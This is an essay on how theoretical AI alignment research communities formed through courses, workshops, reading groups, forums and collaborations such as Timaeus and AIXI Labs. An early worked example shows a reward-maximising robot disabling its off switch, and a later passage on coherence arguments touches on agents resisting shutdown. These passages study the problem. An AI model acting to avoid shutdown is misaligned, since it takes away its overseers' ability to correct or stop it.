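On the reinforcement learning day, participants could choose between programming and proofs. One task for those who chose proofs was to solve the Bellman equation. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to collect reward over time. The value of a state is the total reward the system can expect from that point on, with reward *t* days away multiplied by *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. The Bellman equation states that the value today is today's reward plus *γ* times the expected value tomorrow. If *V* is the list of values for all states, *r* the list of rewards, and *P* the table of probabilities of moving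 from one state to another, then

*V* = *r* + *γPV*.

Moving the last term to the left gives (*I* − *γP*)*V* = *r*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The solution is therefore *V* = (*I* − *γP*)⁻¹*r*.

A careful student also has to show that the inverse exists. If it did not, some nonzero list *V* would satisfy *V* = *γPV*. But each row of *P* contains probabilities that add up to 1, so each entry of *PV* is an average of the entries in *V* and can't be larger in size than the largest of them. Multiplying by *γ* makes it smaller, so the two sides can be equal only if every entry of *V* is zero. The inverse therefore exists.

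A small example shows why this matters for alignment. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit of reward on each day that it runs and nothing when it is off. Its operators switch it off with probability 10% at the end of each running day, and switch it back on with probability 50% at the end of each day off. If *γ* is 0.9, the formula gives a value of 8.59 when the robot is running and 7.03 when it is off. If the robot always ran, the value would be 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Suppose the robot could also give up one day's reward to disable the switch permanently. That would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 8.59. A robot that maximised this reward would therefore disable the switch, even though its designers never gave it a goal of staying on.

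The algebra is not advanced. *4. Exercise Sheet* (Döring, Schmidt and Wille, 2026) gave university students the closely related task of putting the Bellman equation into matrix form. Someone with a mathematics degree could do the exercise in an hour and would mainly gain the vocabulary to read research on reward and agents.

### How much of it is agent foundations?

Only one of the 20 days is titled agent foundations. It covers tiling agents, logical induction, several decision theories, Löb's theorem and the obstacle that theorem creates for self-modifying systems, among other topics. MIRI's first workshop spent eight days on that obstacle alone. One day is enough to learn the results, but not to understand why the remaining problems have gone unsolved for so long.

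Three other closely related days cover ideal agents with unlimited computing power, how agents model their world, and Wentworth's own work on natural abstractions. With these included, agent foundations takes up a fifth of the course, which is more than some newcomers would find elsewhere. A commenter in the 2024 dispute complained that BlueDot, which runs widely used introductory courses on AI safety, had dropped its agent foundations module.

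The course also teaches material that theorists still argue about. The agent foundations day includes coherence arguments, which begin with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could charge it a little for each swap and repeat the cycle indefinitely. According to the notes, an agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it were maximising a single measure of value. A philosopher who had written against this inference objected after the materials came out that an agent could leave some options unranked and still avoid the losses by refusing anything worse than an option it had already turned down. If that is right, theorists have more freedom to design agents that do not resist being switched off. Another reader agreed that the point was true and important, but thought most practical tasks have a complete ranking of outcomes.

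### What happened to the participants?

Lang and colleagues reported that participants in the April course mostly liked it, would recommend it and thought it offered something hard to find elsewhere. They also admitted that the teaching was uneven and that the choice of topics had not convinced everyone. Dovetail's newest fellows soon received the course materials as recommended reading and, by one account, really liked them.

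None of this shows whether the Intensive produces researchers. Iliad does not seem to have published how many participants went on to the Fellowship or how many residents won funding for their proposals. It is also early to judge, since the first Intensive ended only seven months ago and the first Fellowship ended in August.

Iliad's programs are only a partial test of Wentworth's proposal. They select for mathematics, and the conference and courses give theorists venues of their own. But participants also study how companies train their models, and an 11-week fellowship is no longer than the programs Wentworth criticised. The Intensive's participants have mixed backgrounds, so if Iliad recorded what they knew when they arrived, it could check in a few years whether those with a postdoc's knowledge had made more progress on hard problems than talented undergraduates had. With more than 100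 participants a year, Iliad would have a better chance of detecting a difference than almost any other theory program.

### Six weeks in Sydney

Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, from November 3 to December 12, 2025. Its format, several weeks of seminars and visitors devoted to one subject, is more familiar to established mathematicians, who may not want to apply to a course, move to another city for a month and start again as students. The organisers believed that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but "lack a clear entry point", and hoped to set out guiding questions with the help of people at the forefront of AI development.

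Singular learning theory was the obvious route into alignment research for algebraic geometers, because they already study its central quantity. Suppose a model has one adjustable number *w*, and its error is *w*². The error is below 0.0001 when *w* lies between −0.01 and 0.01. If the error is *w*⁴ instead, *w* can lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. As the permitted error *ε* shrinks, the first range shrinks in proportion to *ε*^(1/2) and the second to *ε*^(1/4). The exponent is the theory's measure of complexity, *λ*. Geometers call it the real log canonical threshold and use it to describe how sharply a surface is pinched or folded at a point. They have methods for calculating it in cases too complicated to work out by inspection.

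Simon Pepin Lehalleur explained this connection in an introductory talk, but only on December 9, three days before the end. Edmund Lau of UK AISI had already spoken on a more specialised part of the theory in November. Ronan Hitchcock's talk, also on December 9, addressed the open question of why certain methods of sampling a network's possible settings measure its geometry so well. A probabilist could start working on this well-defined problem without first settling what an agent is.

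Newcomers to agent foundations started earlier. In the first week, Cole Wyeth lectured on Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. The following week, Marcus Hutter presented AIXI, his theoretical agent that uses such predictions to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, and it is not part of the world it reasons about, so it illustrates well why others study embedded agency. Wyeth later lectured on reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets agents reason consistently about other agents as powerful as themselves.

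Kosoy gave seven of the roughly 30 sessions. One applied her theory to Newcomb's paradox, in which an agent makes a choice that someone else has already predicted. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, also spoke, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser discussed how interactive proofs could help people check what an AI model produces. In two question-and-answer sessions, Lau gave an overview of technical safety research and Beba Cibralic discussed policy.

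The programme offered working mathematicians more than a five-day conference could, and people elsewhere could watch some of the talks on YouTube. Visitors could also see Murfet, Hutter and Kosoy approach related questions with quite different mathematics. But the organisers did not publish attendance figures or the guiding questions they had hoped to produce, at least not with the list of talks. Mathematicians who wanted to pursue the research afterwards would still have had to find a collaborator, and perhaps a grant.

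### Three days in London

UK AISI held an alignment conference in central London on October 29–31, 2025, five days before the Sydney programme began. Geoffrey Irving advertised it to users of Lean. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) linked it to UK AISI's Alignment Project, a new £15 million fund for alignment research, and offered some help with travel.

Irving told the Lean users that they could help by verifying the ordinary software that safety depends on, for example by proving that a program that guards a model has no flaw of a certain kind. They could also write mathematical results about safety in a form that a computer can check. Neither task would require a view on what agents are, which makes this one of the easiest ways into the subject for a specialist.

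One reader asked why UK AISI wanted complexity theorists, and Irving pointed to the institute's research agenda. Debate gives one reason. A game that lasts 20 turns, with ten possible moves at each turn, can be played in 10²⁰ ways, far too many for a judge to examine. But if one debater claims the first player can force a win and another denies it, the judge can have them play a single game and check the 20 moves. A debater who knows a winning strategy will win whatever the other does. Complexity theorists have shown that, in an idealised form of debate, a judge with limited computing time can settle a very large class of problems this way. They are well placed to study what happens when the debaters' computing power is also limited, so that even an honest debater may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument.

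The fund has since become a considerable source of work for such people. The UK AI Security Institute now supports 60 alignment projects. One builds on Energy Conserving Descent, a training method that G. Bruno De Luca and the physicist Eva Silverstein developed. In ordinary training, a network's settings move towards lower error like a ball rolling downhill and losing energy to friction, and it is hard to predict where they will settle. In Energy Conserving Descent, the settings keep their energy and continue to move, and their behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The researchers want to test the method on larger models and find out whether they can steer training towards a complex aligned solution rather than a simpler misaligned one.

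This is close to what Wentworth had in mind, since it uses a tool from physics to study which solution training will favour. It is also an experimental project on current neural networks, the kind of work he would not expect from a separate community of theorists. UK AISI has not said whether the researchers came to it through the conference, and a fund of this size could have attracted them without a conference.

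## How did reading groups and online seminars keep scattered theorists in contact?

A mathematician who went home after six weeks in Sydney might have had nobody nearby to ask about a proof. An online reading group can provide people to ask at a fixed time each week. The members agree on a text, read a few pages before each call and bring their questions. MIRI's local groups did this in person, but they needed several interested people in the same city. A weekly 90-minute seminar adds up to 78 hours a year, about twice as long as a five-day conference. Its members can also try a problem, fail and come back the next week.

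### A seminar inside a game

Daniel Murfet and several friends started metauni in January 2021 as a set of virtual lecture spaces, open to anyone, on the online game platform Roblox. Murfet, then at the University of Melbourne, used it for a weekly seminar on Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. One session was scheduled for Thursday, May 8, 2025, from 4 to 5:30 p.m. Participants log in as game characters, walk up to a whiteboard and listen to the speaker by voice chat. People standing close together hear each other more loudly, so two of them can step aside to sort out a difficulty. Those who miss a session can watch a recording.

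Someone new to the theory might spend much of an early session on an example like this one. A model has two adjustable numbers between −1 and 1, and its error is the square of their product. The error is zero whenever either number is zero, so the settings with no error form a cross. About 2% of all settings lie within 0.01 of an arm of the cross, but 5.6% have an error below 0.0001, because the product is also tiny when both numbers are fairly small, such as 0.05 and 0.1.

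This crossing adds a term in log log *n* to Watanabe's formula, after the main terms *nL* and *λ* log *n*. The term is small, since log log *n* is about 2.6 for a million training examples, but even the host did not fully understand it. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, Murfet described a result by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi about simple networks whose layers only multiply and add. As such a network gets deeper, the number in front of log log *n* rises and falls in larger and larger bounces. Murfet could not explain this geometrically, and his friend Simon Pepin Lehalleur was trying to find out why it happens.

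Murfet came to alignment through an email rather than the seminar. He told AXRP that he was reading Watanabe's book with a few students in Melbourne when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to ask what the theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet eventually replied that it probably had no use there. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment and talking to Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who hosted metauni's AI safety reading group. By mid-2023, Murfet had outlined a way to study how structure forms in a neural network during training. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students developed this into the agenda called developmental interpretability.

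When Timaeus announced itself in October 2023, it had no central office. Its members worked together mainly through online seminars and a chat server, and met in person that year at events in Berkeley, Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford. Its listed collaborators included Farrugia-Roberts, independent researcher Zach Furman, and Tom Burns, who had hosted metauni's neuroscience seminar. *Developmental Interpretability*, a website for this research, lists a February 2024 paper by Furman and Edmund Lau on measuring *λ* in larger networks. Rohan Hitchcock, who taught statistical mechanics on metauni, published a paper with Hoogland in July 2025, according to Timaeus. By then Murfet was working at Timaeus too.

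Some of these people would have worked together without Roblox, since Farrugia-Roberts already knew Murfet from the university. The seminar most clearly helped people outside Melbourne, who could watch the recordings and see what to read. The reading list in LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory*, which starts with Watanabe's two textbooks, comes from the metauni seminar.

Newcomers can now also attend the weekly seminar described in *Singular Learning Theory Seminar*, which combines introductory lectures with research talks for graduate students, academics and guests from industry. Anyone can join the mailing list. Hoogland and Murfet both gave talks to an "SLT Seminar" in 2025, probably this one.

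### Exercises for infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of agents that prepare for the worst case within a range of probabilities, is harder to learn from a list of books. In *Infrabayesianism*, a message to an online chat for category theorists, Rogers (2022) wrote that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could follow. Rogers passed on a job advertisement from a program that wanted to create a textbook and exercises.

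Alex Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy, published a problem sheet, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, later that year. Appel wrote that people who had only read about the theory would not be able to prove new results or apply it to other problems. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions and proof sketches, and several others tested the exercises. Parker and Garrod also made a video series for beginners.

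Readers discover the theory's main idea by working through the sheet. Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 60%. An umbrella stall earns $10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, so in the worst case it is worth $3 on average. An ice cream stall earns $10 only if it stays dry, so its worst-case average is $4. But a half share in each stall earns $5 whatever the weather, which is more than $3.50, the average of the two worst cases. A way of valuing things is called *concave* if a mixture is never worth less than the average of its parts. In the exercises, the reader shows that, under certain conditions, every concave valuation is the worst case among a set of ordinary averages.

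Readers used the comments much like a class. One proposed a better definition and gave a shorter proof. Another posted complete solutions on a blog and asked readers to look for mistakes. A third got a statement backwards and corrected it when someone asked. The same reader warned that people who had never learned to write proofs might "think they've proven something when they really haven't".

One of the longer comments contains a small example of this. The writer assumed that if a convex set (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points) includes 0, then multiplying any point in the set by a number between −1 and 1 gives another point in the set. This is true for numbers from 0 to 1, but it can fail for negative numbers. For instance, the set of all numbers up to 0 contains −2, but multiplying −2 by −½ gives 1, which is outside the set. The theorem is true and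 the proof is easy to repair, but nobody replied to point out the mistake. In a weekly group, someone could have stopped the writer at that step.

Gergely Szucs, a mathematician who had worked with Kosoy for two years, taught an online course on the learning theory that her agenda builds on. The course was planned for six weeks at four hours a week, and was meant for people with the skills of a university mathematics major. Recordings of the lectures and homework discussions are online, so later students can follow the material.

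### From a community website to AIXI Labs

Marcus Hutter's theory of universal artificial intelligence had an academic community before alignment researchers took much interest in it. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. *AIT&ML Community Hub* (Hutter, 2025) announced a website for researchers in the field on July 28, two days before a free symposium in London that people could also attend online. The previous symposium in the series was three years earlier.

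The website was meant to keep people in touch in the meantime. Cole Wyeth, who built most of it, wrote in *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)* that Hutter wanted more regular meetings and more senior researchers to advise students, because more people were applying to him than he could supervise. Boumediene Hamzi planned a reading group on the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A reader who asked why the group needed its own site was told that most of these researchers were not part of the LessWrong community.

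Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar, who had also helped with the community, went on to start a research organisation, AIXI Labs. In 2026 it announced that it was working with two research fellows of its own and two PIBBSS fellows, hiring machine learning researchers and preparing a symposium in Oxford. The UK AISI's Alignment Project was one of its funders. The hub still held regular research meetings, open to people who wanted to follow the subject more casually.

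Wyeth would probably have worked with Hutter's ideas without the website. It more clearly helps newcomers, because a student whom Hutter has no time to supervise can still meet other people who know the theory. But Wyeth now thinks powerful AI may arrive soon and is moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations to more direct safety research, so the meetings may become less useful to people who want to study the foundations for their own sake.

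### What could forum comments do for mathematics?

A written forum lets people in distant time zones discuss a proof without having to meet at the same time. In late 2014, MIRI wanted more people with mathematical training to be able to collaborate and catch up on one another's work. LessWrong had hosted some of their discussions, but technical research had never been a complete fit for the site.

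MIRI's *Welcome!* introduced a forum for subjects such as the Löbian obstacle, updateless decision theory and corrigibility. Anyone could read the forum, but only invited members could post or comment. It already held several months of research when MIRI opened it to the public in March 2015 as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum.

Requiring an invitation kept the forum's discussions technical, but it also prevented strangers from asking basic questions or pointing out errors. The new Alignment Forum absorbed that forum in 2018. It also restricts who can post, but its posts appear on LessWrong as well, where any member can comment. This gave theorists a much larger audience, though most of its members could not check a difficult proof.

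Comments are useful when people use the same word for different things. After Timaeus's announcement, one reader asked whether anyone had shown that phase transitions occur in the training of realistic neural networks. The reader knew that a network's error often falls suddenly, but did not think this was enough to show a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

The reply, almost certainly from Murfet, distinguished two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, a network in training stays near one solution for a while and then moves towards another. In a Bayesian transition, an ideal learner switches its preference from one solution to another as it sees more data. Singular learning theory connects the two, because a Bayesian transition can underlie a dynamical one if the later, more accurate solution is also more complex. The reply conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian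 transitions in realistic networks, though the writer was fairly confident that they exist. The reader then restated the distinction to check it, and suggested that researchers should always say which kind they mean.

Comments can also challenge an assumption that a group of specialists takes for granted. When AIXI Labs wrote that increasingly powerful agents trained over long periods would come to resemble AIXI, one reader objected that this might be true of agents a theorist can define, but not of the systems companies build. AIXI maximises reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal of what they want and choose training methods that make the signal harder to misread or manipulate. The reader therefore thought theorists should study agents that try to work out what people want. A reading group that had spent months on Hutter's textbook might be less likely to raise this objection.

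Neither exchange required anyone to spend a day checking a proof. The founders of the Alignment Journal found that few forum posts get that kind of attention, and the mistake in the infra-Bayesian exercise shows that even a short proof can go unchecked. A weekly seminar is better for checking proofs, because the speaker has to present each step to people who can interrupt.

### Why groups fade

Reading groups lose members even when the text is not mathematical. In September 2014 Katja Grace started a weekly online group on *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the risks of advanced AI. According to LessWrong's *Reading Group*, the first discussion received 233 comments and the eleventh, ten weeks later, received 50. Comments are only a rough guide to attendance, since a first discussion attracts curious people, and Grace continued the group through the end of the book in March 2015.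 But in a mathematics group, someone who misses two chapters may also be unable to follow the third.

| Group | Organiser | Text or subject | Format | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metauni seminar | Daniel Murfet | Singular learning theory | 90 minutes a week on Roblox | Scheduled for May 2025 |
| Universal AI community | Marcus Hutter, Cole Wyeth and Boumediene Hamzi | Algorithmic information theory | Regular research meetings; a textbook group planned in 2025 | Meetings continuing in 2026 |
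| *Superintelligence* group | Katja Grace | Nick Bostrom's book | Weekly written discussion | Finished the book in March 2015 |
| AI-Plans reading groups | A different leader for each | Papers on several subjects, including agent foundations | Ten weekly 90-minute sessions on Discord | Undated |

Many groups also depend on one person. By May 2025, Murfet's seminar was the only one on metauni's schedule, and eight others, including those of Farrugia-Roberts, Burns and Hitchcock, were listed as off. A group can survive a few absent members, but it usually stops if the only person who understands the text takes a new job or no longer has time.

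AI-Plans' *Weekly AI Alignment Paper Reading Groups* describes one way to reduce this dependence. Different people led the groups, and each participant chose a research area. The groups also ran for ten weeks, a more manageable commitment than an open-ended seminar. Fifty-two people signed up across all the groups, but that figure doesn't show how many were still attending in the tenth week.

People who can guide others seem harder to find than people who want to learn. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (2025) is an organiser's account of a program in which participants were to work on the hardest part of alignment for up to five weeks. The program attracted 298 applicants, about half of them with doctorates, but the organiser had badly underestimated the work of writing a guide to each subject. Even the more technical members of the team had to learn a lot of mathematics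 first, which delayed the start. The organiser planned to begin next time with a simple reading list that included the infra-Bayesian exercises.

Most groups leave little evidence of how they ended, because organisers have little reason to announce the last meeting. LessWrong's list includes a reading group that Rubi Hudson proposed on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people or machines to a good result. Hudson also worked with Johannes Treutlein and two others on a closely related subject, scoring rules for forecasts that affect their own outcomes. The group may have contributed to that research, or it may have met only a few times. A short final post listing the attendance, the chapters covered and any joint work would have let readers tell.

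## Did the gatherings produce lasting collaborations?

A few lasting collaborations probably began at these gatherings. Most of the best-known ones began elsewhere, by email, at a university or in MIRI's office. The gatherings then helped people find money, colleagues or time to talk.

Evidence that a gathering led to lasting collaboration comes in three grades. The weakest is a participant's account of a conversation that changed their research, which may be accurate but is hard for others to check. A joint publication is stronger because it proves that people finished something together. The strongest is joint work that continues for at least a year after the event. Even then, the event may not have caused the collaboration, so how the collaborators first met also matters.

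### Demski's account

Abram Demski's essay on his research in 2025 is the fullest account by any participant. Over a decade in AI safety, he had watched research partners begin with a sense of a common project and then slowly drift apart. He attributed this to the field's lack of agreed methods, which leaves researchers to judge their progress by their own taste. Two people whose taste seems the same eventually disagree about something important and part ways.

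He felt the trend reverse in spring 2025, after his conversation with Scott Garrabrant at Carnegie Mellon. While developing the ideas from that conversation into a paper for ILIAD's 2025 conference, he was surprised to find several of his colleagues' theories fitting together. He drew on Garrabrant's finite factored sets and Andrew Critch's work on the boundaries of agents. He had admired finite factored sets for years without needing them, but now they felt like the start of a calculation he wanted to finish.

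But Demski wrote the paper alone, and he developed the ideas differently from how Garrabrant had intended. Garrabrant later explained some significant differences between the two versions, and Demski remained interested in both. The conversation clearly influenced Demski's paper, but it does not seem to have led to a joint one.

The essay also suggests that gatherings and regular contact are not enough to keep theorists together. Demski had attended MIRI's workshops, worked at MIRI for years and written a paper for the first ILIAD conference in 2024, yet he described the whole period before spring 2025 as one of drifting apart.

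Another paper for the 2025 conference affected Demski without any memorable conversation. For several years he had found the ideas of Sam Eisenstat, a former colleague at MIRI, about the nature of concepts murky. Eisenstat's paper on "condensation" made some of them clear. It also made John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which Demski had long considered interesting, feel like something he could use. ILIAD gave Eisenstat somewhere to send the paper, though Demski doesn't say whether Eisenstat would have written it anyway.

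One enthusiastic essay is weak evidence of how the average participant fared, because people rarely publish essays about conversations that led nowhere. If 35 people attend a workshop and one of them writes about a breakthrough, the other 34 may have had equally good weeks or wasted their time.

### What are natural latents and condensation?

Wentworth's theory of shared concepts centers on the natural latent. This is a hidden fact that any one of several observations is enough to reveal, and that accounts for everything the observations have in common.

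Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. Someone draws a coin, tosses it 3,000 times and gives each of three people the results of a different 1,000 tosses. Each person sees about 300 heads or about 700, so each can tell which kind of coin it was. Once they know the kind, one person's results don't help to predict another's. The kind of coin is therefore a natural latent, and all three people have a reason to form that concept, however differently they think. If each person had seen only one toss, their best guess would be right 70% of the time, and the kind of coin would not be a natural latent.

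If AI systems form concepts for similar reasons, developers could hope to describe a goal in terms that the system also uses.

Eisenstat's theory covers data with more layers. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with how short a record of the data can be. A well-compressed file is short, but a reader usually has to unpack all of it to answer a single question. Condensation measures how much a reader has to retrieve to answer whichever questions come up.

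Demski imagines an information desk where each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. If visitors ask about the flow of water and the growth of animal populations, each answer needs the same 20 pages on differential equations and 10 pages of its own.

| Arrangement of the notebooks | Pages fetched for one question | Pages fetched for both |
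|---|---|---|
| One notebook containing everything | 40 | 40 |
| A complete notebook for each question | 30 | 60 |
| A shared notebook of 20 pages and a separate one of 10 for each question | 30 | 40 |

The last arrangement is never worse than the others. It also makes differential equations a separate subject, although nobody asked the clerks to look for one. Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the same data almost as well as possible, each can approximately translate the other's concepts into their own.

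Demski believes the theories differ because a natural latent has to be something that several observations share, while condensation also keeps information that matters to only one question, such as the ten pages about water. In the coin example, condensation would record the kind of coin once and the luck of each person's tosses separately.

### What followed in 2026

Gillen and Chiang wrote *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) during the London residency that PIBBSS and Iliad ran that winter. In it, they worked out how the two theories fit together. Their main example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. All four clusters in a dataset have the same shape, but that shape varies between datasets.

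One way to model the points is to predict each from all those before it. This is efficient for anyone who wants all 36, but someone who wants only the last point has to retrieve information about all the others. A better model separately stores the common shape, the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the random position of each point. Answering most questions then requires only a few of these pieces, and they match the concepts a person would use to describe the picture.

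Gillen and Chiang also proved that a natural latent gives a simple condensation, with one notebook shared by all the questions and a separate one for each question. Conversely, any good condensation contains a slightly weaker kind of natural latent, which one can still work out if any single observation is missing. Wentworth's result that two natural latents of the same data determine each other is a special case of Eisenstat's result about translation.

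Demski kept working on the subject too. His follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), came out of conversations with Eisenstat, so the two were still exchanging ideas after the conference. But at least one newcomer became interested without a meeting. In *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner (2026) describes being drawn in by the 40-page paper and wanting to see why LessWrong readers liked it.

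Eisenstat then published the first part of a research program, *Research directions in condensation* (2026), and asked anyone working seriously on its problems to contact him. One problem is that a perfect condensation requires any single relevant observation to reveal each hidden fact, which real data rarely allow. Eisenstat therefore proposed a looser version, in which a large enough number of observations reveals each fact.

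Eisenstat illustrated it with a set of dice, each with its own unknown bias. Each observation is the sum of two of the dice, rolled once each. A single sum gives little information about either die, but someone could work out a die's bias from enough sums that include it. Eisenstat admits that this example is artificial. Pictures are harder. Someone can locate a tree without looking at one small twig, so the tree and the twig are easy to treat separately. How to separate the tree from a branch that makes up half of it is much less clear.

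Eisenstat thanked Kaarel Hänni and James Cook for some of the ideas, and Cook and Jeremy Gillen for comments. This brought the number of people who had contributed ideas, comments or explanations to at least seven, including Demski, Chiang, Kirchner and Eisenstat. That is a good response to a difficult paper in such a small field. The ILIAD paper prompted these contributions, but only Gillen and Chiang's post is a joint publication that clearly came out of a gathering. The post is less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether they will continue to work together.

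### Who stayed from MIRI's workshops?

Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat met years before 2025. According to the participant lists on MIRI's website, all three attended a workshop in Berkeley on November 11–13, 2016, along with Critch. All four attended another workshop a year later, and by then Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat worked at MIRI.

The 2025 gatherings therefore revived old ties instead of creating new ones. That may still be valuable. The agent foundations team lost its employer in June 2024, and nine months later the Carnegie Mellon meeting brought at least two of its former members together for five days. But if the only goal were to reunite a few former colleagues, renting a house for a week would be much cheaper.

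The lists also roughly indicate who stayed in contact with the field. MIRI named 65 people at its ten workshops between April 2016 and July 2018, not counting the 2016 colloquium, for which it named only institutions. Garrabrant was an announced speaker at the first ILIAD conference, and Critch is on the 2025 list of confirmed attendees preserved by Longterm Wiki. Demski and Eisenstat wrote papers for ILIAD. These four are about 6% of the 65.

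All four had worked at MIRI and were among the 13 participants in November 2016, most of whom had attended earlier workshops. None of the 17 participants in the April 2017 machine learning workshop are among the names ILIAD announced. This suggests that people already committed to agent foundations were the most likely to return, so their return is only weak evidence that any one workshop changed their careers.

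The true number who stayed is certainly higher. ILIAD named only a small share of its participants in 2024 and 2025, and there is no comparable public list for 2026. Some people also stayed in alignment without appearing on ILIAD's lists. Evan Hubinger and Linda Linsefors attended the July 2018 workshop. Hubinger became the first MATS mentor, and Linsefors helps run AI Safety Camp. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, attended a MIRI workshop in August 2016 and asked basic questions at lectures on singular learning theory seven years later.

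Three people from MIRI's earlier workshops also reappear:

- Vanessa Kosoy attended a workshop on logical uncertainty in May 2015 and was an announced speaker at ILIAD in 2024.
- Jacob Hilton attended the same workshop, as well as the Oxford one in November 2013, and was on the ODYSSEY list in 2025.
- Jess Riedel, who ran the Proceedings of ILIAD, joined Demski at a three-day workshop in June 2015 on how an agent can reason about a successor cleverer than itself.

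All three were already interested enough in the subject to spend a weekend on it in 2015, so they might have returned to it nine or ten years later even without the workshops.

Attendance lists can also miss productive partnerships. Alex Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy, attended MIRI workshops in 2017 and 2018, but MIRI never listed the two at the same workshop.

### Cole Wyeth and AIXI Labs

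Demski's most promising new connection from 2025 was with Cole Wyeth, which lasted from the Carnegie Mellon meeting in March until at least that autumn. He doesn't say whether they had met before, and they do not seem to have published anything together. The evidence is therefore one participant's account of a friendly and useful exchange.

Wyeth later founded AIXI Labs. According to a job advertisement from the organisation, its core team consists of Wyeth, Marcus Hutter as research director and Aram Ebtekar as founding research scientist. In the author profile *Cole Wyeth*, Wyeth describes being a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo with Hutter as an adviser. The central partnership therefore has an ordinary academic origin, and AIXI Labs does not credit any conference with starting it in its announcement.

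The founders of AIXI Labs want to make a stronger technical case that superintelligent AI is dangerous, and to develop cautious versions of Hutter's ideal agent that could make real systems safer. They already knew each other, but the theorists' network has still helped them. AIXI Labs has worked with PIBBSS fellows, and PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, is its legal sponsor.

### How the founders of Timaeus met

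Timaeus has one of the best records of lasting joint work in theoretical alignment, but an email contributed more to its origin than any conference. Daniel Murfet missed Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's first message about singular learning theory and alignment. He told AXRP that Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, "to his credit". Murfet was also ready to listen because he was finding it hard to continue his mathematics. He had seen it as a small contribution to a very long human effort, and he now believed that a machine might soon do the same work in seconds, for a few cents.

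Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden founded Timaeus with Gietelink Oldenziel. Hoogland and van Wingerden both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam, so they may have known each other before they became interested in alignment. In a 2026 interview on the Manifold podcast, Hoogland called MATS the turning point that led him to work on AI safety full time.

MATS goes further and traces developmental interpretability, through two conferences, to his time as a fellow. The dates only partly support this. The first conference was held in Berkeley in June and July 2023, but planning for Timaeus began in June, and Murfet had outlined the agenda by about mid-2023. The conference may well have helped the group recruit and refine its ideas, but largely the same people were developing the conference, the agenda and the organisation at the same time.

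MATS has a good reason to tell the story in its own favor, but Timaeus's initial funding is more concrete evidence of the program's influence. Evan Hubinger, Hoogland's mentor at MATS, was one of the lead donors behind the $142,000 grant that started Timaeus, and he also became an adviser. A physicist with an unusual idea and no history in alignment would have found it much harder to get that support.

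The collaboration has lasted for about three years. In 2026 Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and their colleague Marco Cozzi joined Geoffrey Irving and two other researchers from UK AISI to found Resolution. They hope to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to combine several kinds of theory with experiments. They said their experience working together was one of the main reasons for the merger. They also want to use AI to automate much of the research, which would be expensive for a small group.

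The founders argued for putting theorists in one building because separate groups that share ideas every six months will have very few chances to learn from each other if superintelligence is only a few years away. The argument applies even more strongly to yearly conferences. Over three years, a twice-yearly exchange happens six times and an annual conference three times, while two people who have lunch together once a week would talk about 150 times. On this argument, a conference can introduce people, but they then need to work in the same place.

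### How the founders of Simplex met

Gietelink Oldenziel also connected the founders of Simplex, as they explained in AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024). Shai was a neuroscientist who trained rats to do simple tasks. He had been excited by computational mechanics years earlier but had never managed to use it. ChatGPT shook his beliefs about intelligence, because its design seemed much too simple to produce such complicated behaviour.

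Shai met Gietelink Oldenziel at a rationalist event that Shai hadn't been invited to. They started talking about rats and ways to measure the simplicity of a theory, and Shai was soon explaining computational mechanics. Gietelink Oldenziel later wrote to Riechers, a physicist who had done his doctorate in James Crutchfield's group, and told him that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded "like a crazy person" but was worried enough about AI to hear him out.

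Both scientists objected that computational mechanics is about processes that unfold over time, whereas in the networks behind ChatGPT information flows in one direction, from input to output. Riechers eventually saw that the theory could describe how the network's internal state changes as it reads more of a text. Meanwhile, Shai contacted Sarah Marzen, who also worked on computational mechanics. The four began to meet and look for ways to apply the theory to neural networks.

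Murfet, Shai and Riechers therefore all first told Gietelink Oldenziel that their theory would not help. At a conference, each conversation might have ended there. He could change their minds because he kept in touch for weeks or months, which anyone can do by email.

Shai and Riechers might have met without him, since they worked on the same unusual theory and both knew Marzen or came to know her. It is less likely that they would have applied the theory to AI so soon. Riechers was about to take a tenure-track position in Spain, and he believed he had nothing to contribute to AI safety.

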